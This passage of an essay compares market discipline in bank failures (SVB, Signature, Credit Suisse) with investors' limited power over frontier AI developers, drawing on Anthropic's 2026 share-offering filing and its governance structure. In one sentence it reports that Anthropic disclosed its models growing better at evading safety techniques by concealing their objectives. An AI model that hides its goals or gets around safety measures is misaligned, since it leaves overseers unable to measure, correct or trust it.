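Officials took about two days to use that power in March 2023. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) ranks SVB as the 16th-largest American bank at the time and Signature as the 29th. Few people had thought either was too big to fail. Protecting the two banks' uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, about 7% of the estimated $231.1 billion they held at the end of 2022. Without that protection, depositors would have lost more than 7% of the uninsured deposits that remained after the runs.

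The FDIC recovered the cost through a special charge on 110 banks with more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits each. The charge spared taxpayers but did nothing to restore depositors' incentive to watch their banks, because SVB's depositors got all their money back and banks that had not failed paid for it.

The guarantee may still have been the right decision. GAO found that deposit outflows from banks outside the largest 25 slowed in the following week and then stabilized, though nobody can know what would have happened without the guarantee. But officials who have to stop a panic tend to give more weight to the immediate danger than to the effect on depositors' behavior years later. Depositors know this, so they may not believe that they will bear losses above the legal limit of $250,000.

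The rescue did not protect shareholders or bondholders at either bank, and the Congressional Research Service argues that bondholders at other banks therefore still have a reason to monitor risk. But the two banks got far more of their funding from uninsured deposits than from bonds. The reforms had focused on making bondholders bear losses at the very largest banks, while the crisis came from depositors at smaller ones.

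Congress has since required a failed bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank, and widened GAO's review when officials use the exception. These rules may lead officials to supervise banks more carefully, but don't stop them from protecting depositors again.

### Credit Suisse

A week after the American guarantee, the Swiss authorities faced the failure of Credit Suisse, the kind of failure the reforms were meant to handle. Credit Suisse was one of the world's systemically important banks, and it had issued large amounts of debt that could absorb losses. Duffie had written in 2020 that it was not yet clear whether governments would have the resolve to bail in the creditors of such a bank.

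On March 19, 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse with the help of public guarantees and central bank loans. The authorities had prepared a plan to convert Credit Suisse's ordinary bail-in bonds into shares, but decided that a takeover was less dangerous, so those bonds kept their full value.

Holders of Credit Suisse's additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds lost everything when Finma, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered the bank to write the bonds off, about 16 billion Swiss francs in total. Regulators count AT1 bonds as part of a bank's capital because the bank can write them off or convert them into shares when it is in serious trouble. Shareholders, who normally lose money first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

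The prices of other banks' AT1 bonds fell sharply the next day. European and British regulators quickly said they would make shareholders absorb losses before AT1 holders. The Swiss bonds had unusual terms that allowed a complete write-off, so investors could have known they might lose everything. But many had evidently not expected to lose everything while shareholders were paid.

The case showed that investors in a giant bank can lose a great deal of money even when the government supports the bank, which should make holders of similar bonds more careful. But holders of the much larger stock of ordinary bail-in bonds were rescued in practice, and shareholders did better than the usual order of losses would have allowed. If investors can't predict who will bear the losses when a bank fails, a bond's price becomes a less reliable measure of the bank's risk, because it also reflects guesses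 about what officials will do.

The courts may still change who bears the loss. In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court canceled Finma's order to write off Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. It found that the bonds' conditions for a write-off had not been met and that the government's emergency decree did not provide a valid legal basis for one. Finma and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, reported that UBS could end up owing billions or nothing.

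Other rulings have since gone the government's way:

- **July 2026:** An appeals court in New York rejected a case that Credit Suisse bondholders had brought against Switzerland, according to Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*.
- **September 2026:** Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, described a decision in which the Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue.
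- **October 2026:** The Federal Supreme Court ruled that the finance ministry had acted lawfully when it cut or canceled bonuses for Credit Suisse's senior managers, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reported.

The bonus decision overturned a ruling by a lower court that had also sided with the bondholders. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court thought the lower court had read the law too narrowly. That may help the government in the AT1 bond case, but it doesn't settle whether the bonds' terms allowed the write-off. The case was still pending on October 22, 2026. The bondholders were the only large group of creditors that lost money in the rescue, and if they win, they may be able to recover some of it.

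## What does the bank record suggest about investors in AI developers?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bank record gives only limited support to the hope that investors will keep these companies from taking dangerous risks. Investors in banks often noticed threats to their own money, but they seldom clearly changed what managers did, and they had no financial reason to consider harm to anyone else. The worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who had never invested in the company responsible.

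The table applies the four conditions for market discipline to both industries. The right-hand column is inference, because investors in AI developers have almost no track record to study.

| Condition | Evidence about banks | Inference about AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Investors can see the risk | They could rank banks by risk in calm years, but missed dangers common to all of them | Catastrophic risk is harder to see than bad loans |
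| They expect to bear the loss | They were more careful when they had more to lose | They would bear a small part of a catastrophe |
| They can act in time | Depositors could leave within a day, but often left too late | Shareholders can sell, but the company keeps their money |
| Managers respond | The evidence is weak, except where an investor controlled the bank | Founders may hold most of the votes |

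### What investors can see

American banks publish accounts every quarter in a standard format. Anyone could have worked out from SVB's accounts that its unrealized losses had used up its core capital, yet share prices gave no useful warning before the run.

Investors have no comparable figure for the risk that an AI model will escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. They have mostly descriptions of such risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, by one count (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

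*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how aligned the models are, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend, "may decline as a result". A similar warning from a bank would be that its method of finding bad loans might become less reliable.

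Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it had little about risks to the public. Chakravorti's complaint is partly about the purpose of such filings, in which companies have to tell investors what could hurt their investment.

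Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, and these tests are probably the nearest thing to a bank's capital ratio. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites reports that leading developers rushed some tests or ran them only after releasing the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but an investor can't use that to estimate the chance that one company's next model will cause a disaster this year.

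### How much of a catastrophe would investors pay for?

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its technology has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay whatever the company still owes. If the disaster bankrupts the developer, they lose $500 billion. Their expected loss is therefore at most $0.5 billion a year, and the other $9.5 billion falls on victims, insurers and governments.

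A safety measure that removed this risk for $2 billion a year would be a bargain for the public, but it would leave shareholders $1.5 billion a year worse off. On financial grounds alone, they would support it only if it cost less than $0.5 billion a year.

Even if investors knew the risk exactly, it would barely affect the share price. A company that earns $50 billion a year forever is worth $500 billion to investors who want a 10% return. If they also face a 0.1% yearly chance of losing everything, they need a return of about 10.1%, and the company's value falls by 1%, to about $495 billion. By comparison, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on their second day of trading, from near $83 to a close of $88.91, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

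The numbers in the example are invented, but moderate changes to them don't change the answer much. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at that closing price, and the shareholders of a company that size would bear 15% of the damage instead of 5%. A law could also make shareholders pay an additional amount equal to what their shares were worth, a harsher version of the double liability that American bank shareholders once faced. The shareholders of the $500 billion company would then still bear only 10% of the damage.

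When a bank fails, most of the direct loss is money that somebody put into the bank. When the assets of the hypothetical bank in the first section fell from 100 to 81, its shareholders, subordinated creditors and uninsured depositors lost 11 of the 19, and the deposit insurer lost 8. A government could in principle give those creditors a reason to watch the bank by refusing to rescue them. An AI disaster, by contrast, could kill people and destroy property that the developer doesn't own, so investors would have too little at stake even if everyone knew that the government wouldn't rescue them.

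Insurance could cover only a small part of the gap. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, estimates that the largest commercial policies cover one firm for at most about $20 billion. The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, would put more private capital at risk, but probably far too little to matter compared with $10 trillion.

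Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they also care about future profits and about winning what they see as a race to decide humanity's future. This is a fair objection to the example, which counts only money. People who run or fund AI companies have other reasons not to want a catastrophe, including that it would affect them too. But that kind of caution isn't market discipline, because it doesn't depend on investors threatening to withhold money.

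### Would the government protect AI investors?

Bank creditors charged less for risk when they expected a rescue. People who discuss whether AI investors expect a rescue often don't distinguish between two events. The AI boom could end and developers could run out of money without having harmed the public, or a developer's technology could cause a disaster.

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon backed away from the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes, because the impression gives officials a reason to keep policy favorable and reassures anyone nervous about funding a data center.

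The impression has some basis. AI companies have driven much of the rise in the stock market, OpenAI has deals with many other companies and governments, and the United States wants to stay ahead in the technology. Leicht still thinks a rescue unlikely, for three reasons:

- **Jobs and strategic value:** OpenAI employs few people, unlike the carmakers that the government rescued in 2008 and 2009. A collapse would also make people doubt that AI was as important as its developers had claimed.
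- **Reusable assets:** Other companies could take over the data centers and hire the staff.
- **Unpopularity:** Voters dislike AI companies, and would dislike a bailout of them too.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* (November 2026) that investors may be assuming the government will bail them out as it did in 2008. He argued that Congress should make clear that there will be no bailout. Political Wire relayed a report that he would propose a resolution to that effect (*Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, 2026). Quartz reports that the White House and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also rejected a bailout.

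Bank creditors heard similar promises after 2008 and still thought a rescue was very likely. But when officials protected SVB's depositors in 2023, they let its shareholders lose everything. Most of the money in frontier developers comes from shareholders, whom bank rescues have usually protected least. A rescue of an AI developer might keep its models running without protecting its investors.

Trout considers the second event, a disaster that a developer causes. The argument that the government would help depends on the damage being large enough to force an emergency response, which Trout thinks is possible, and on officials seeing the industry as vital to the economy or national security, as both parties increasingly do.

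However, Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the companies responsible got little lasting help, although they relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster may also provoke a backlash against an industry. The American and Japanese nuclear industries faced a severe one from the public and regulators after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Trout points out that the more people expect a backlash, the less they should expect a rescue.

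A government can also shield a developer without rescuing its investors, for example by capping the damages that victims can claim, paying for the clean-up or blocking safety rules. In the example, suppose a law limits the developer's liability to $20 billion and the company otherwise survives intact. Investors' expected loss from the catastrophe then falls from $0.5 billion a year to $0.02 billion without a bailout, and Schiff's promise would not prevent this.

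The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists help the American government already gives, including direct investment, tax credits for data centers and assistance with foreign sales. This help makes expansion cheaper, but most of it would not reduce what a developer owed after a disaster.

### Selling shares does not take money out of the company

Depositors who leave a bank take cash out of it, but shareholders sell their shares to other investors, so neither the sale nor a fall in the share price takes cash from the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to retain about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that it already had $131 billion on hand.

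Developers therefore can't suffer the kind of run that closed SVB. This protects them from failing because of a panic, but it also means their investors lack the strongest form of pressure that a bank's funders have. Investors regain some influence when a developer needs more money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. But investors lose that influence if a company can pay for its plans from its own earnings, as Bliss pointed out about banks, and accounts differ on whether Anthropic can. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will lose billions in its first years on the stock market, while Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

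Anthropic's business partners may have more leverage than its ordinary shareholders. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, and Anthropic can still ask it for another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. A partner could refuse to provide chips or money to a developer it considered reckless. But suppliers earn more when Anthropic buys more computing power, so a slowdown would reduce both their sales and the value of their shares.

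Lenders who finance chips and data centers can refuse to lend again, but they need to know whether the borrower will repay them, which is a different question from whether its models are safe.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can change

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Holder | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors, among others | A | At most 49.9% of votes on general matters |
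| A company owned by the seven co-founders | F (a single share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Mainly strategic business partners | N | None, except where the law requires it |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters only |

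The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to help keep the company to its public mission. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google are among the partners with non-voting shares.

If every holder of Class A shares voted for a stricter safety policy and the founders' company voted against it, the policy would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They can't replace most of the board either, because the trust chooses those directors.

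If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Public investors would then have real power over general matters, but the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents a similar check as a protection for stockholders, who would need a larger majority to use it as the technology became more powerful.

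The structure also stops shareholders from demanding more risk. This may be an advantage, since banks with a powerful owner tended to be riskier. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Restraint then has to come from the founders and the trust. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $21 billion at the second day's closing price, though the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Bank chief executives also had a great deal of money in their companies before 2008, but this didn't make their banks safer.

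Such arrangements have had a poor start. Fortune (2026) described a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies that let guardians of a mission overrule investors. Anthropic was one of the three for-profit examples. Of the other two, one had failed and one had gone through a crisis. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* also suggested that the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well suited to ensuring safety.

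Investors can also influence a company without formal votes. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible for the firing left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Investors clearly helped change a decision at a frontier developer, which shows that they could put a board under great pressure when they wanted something badly enough. But people still dispute why the board acted, so the case doesn't show that investors wanted OpenAI to take more risk.

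Investors don't seem to insist on voting rights before they buy shares. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Research is still inconclusive on whether having multiple share classes adds value, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (Adams, 2026).

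### Why AI investors might do better than bank creditors

A failing bank can replace worried depositors with insured ones, who have no reason to check how risky the bank is. But an AI developer whose investors refuse to put in more money has to persuade other people to risk theirs.

Some of those investors are unusually well informed. Google, for example, builds frontier models itself, so it should understand the technology far better than most bondholders understood a bank's loans.

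Developers also depend on their reputation with customers. Trout argues that competition already pushes them to fix frequent faults, such as chatbots presenting invented claims as fact, because customers prefer reliable products. Preventing a rare disaster, however, brings no obvious commercial advantage. But Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its own business, which gives investors some reason to care about the whole industry's safety.

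After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plant operators acted on that shared interest by setting up an organization to inspect one another's plants. They later made membership a condition of insurance from their jointly owned insurer. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it has relied on a federal regulator with the power to revoke licenses. That reliance fits the finding that subordinated debt seemed to restrain banks only in countries where regulation was already fairly strong.

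Investors who own shares in thousands of companies have another reason for caution that the $500 billion example leaves out. Damage of $10 trillion would also reduce the value of their other holdings, so they could benefit from paying for safety measures that the developer's other shareholders would reject. They would still need votes or some other way to influence managers.

### Why they might do worse

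Frontier developers get most of their money from shareholders, who keep all the gains from success. A company with little debt has few creditors to shift risk onto, but it can still shift risk onto the public. Suppose the developer in the example could avoid the yearly risk by releasing its models more slowly, but would lose $5 billion a year in profit. Faster releases would leave shareholders $4.5 billion a year better off and everyone else $9.5 billion a year worse off.

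Investors in AI developers also have no early catastrophes to learn from, whereas thousands of banks have failed, and the losses at Lehman seem to have made other banks' creditors more careful. Investors can learn very little about the risk of a rare disaster from a few quiet years. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is still about 90%. In either case, investors could easily take a decade of calm as proof of safety, much as bank creditors took comfort from the calm before 2007.

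Trout argues that for many AI startups, falling behind rivals is a more immediate threat to survival than causing a rare disaster. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to competitors if it fails to use AI to improve AI. An investor who withdrew from one developer for moving too fast might mainly help another that was moving just as fast.

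A developer can also lose sales by limiting how customers may use its technology. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause customers to delay or cancel purchases. A shareholder who cared only about revenue might want the company to drop those limits.

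### What a test of investor influence would need

Trout's article is theoretical, and neither Leicht's essay nor the commentary on Anthropic's filing tests whether investors have changed a developer's decisions about safety. Bliss and Flannery's test of influence was inconclusive even with 107 banks to study. A similar test of AI developers would be harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers, Anthropic's shares began trading only on November 19, 2026, and researchers have no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk a developer is taking.

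Researchers could start by studying how share prices move when a developer delays a model for safety reasons or reports a serious incident. That would show whether investors reward caution. To find out whether investors influence developers, researchers would also need cases in which a developer changed its plans because of what investors did or were likely to do. They would have to rule out pressure from regulators, customers and the developer's own staff.
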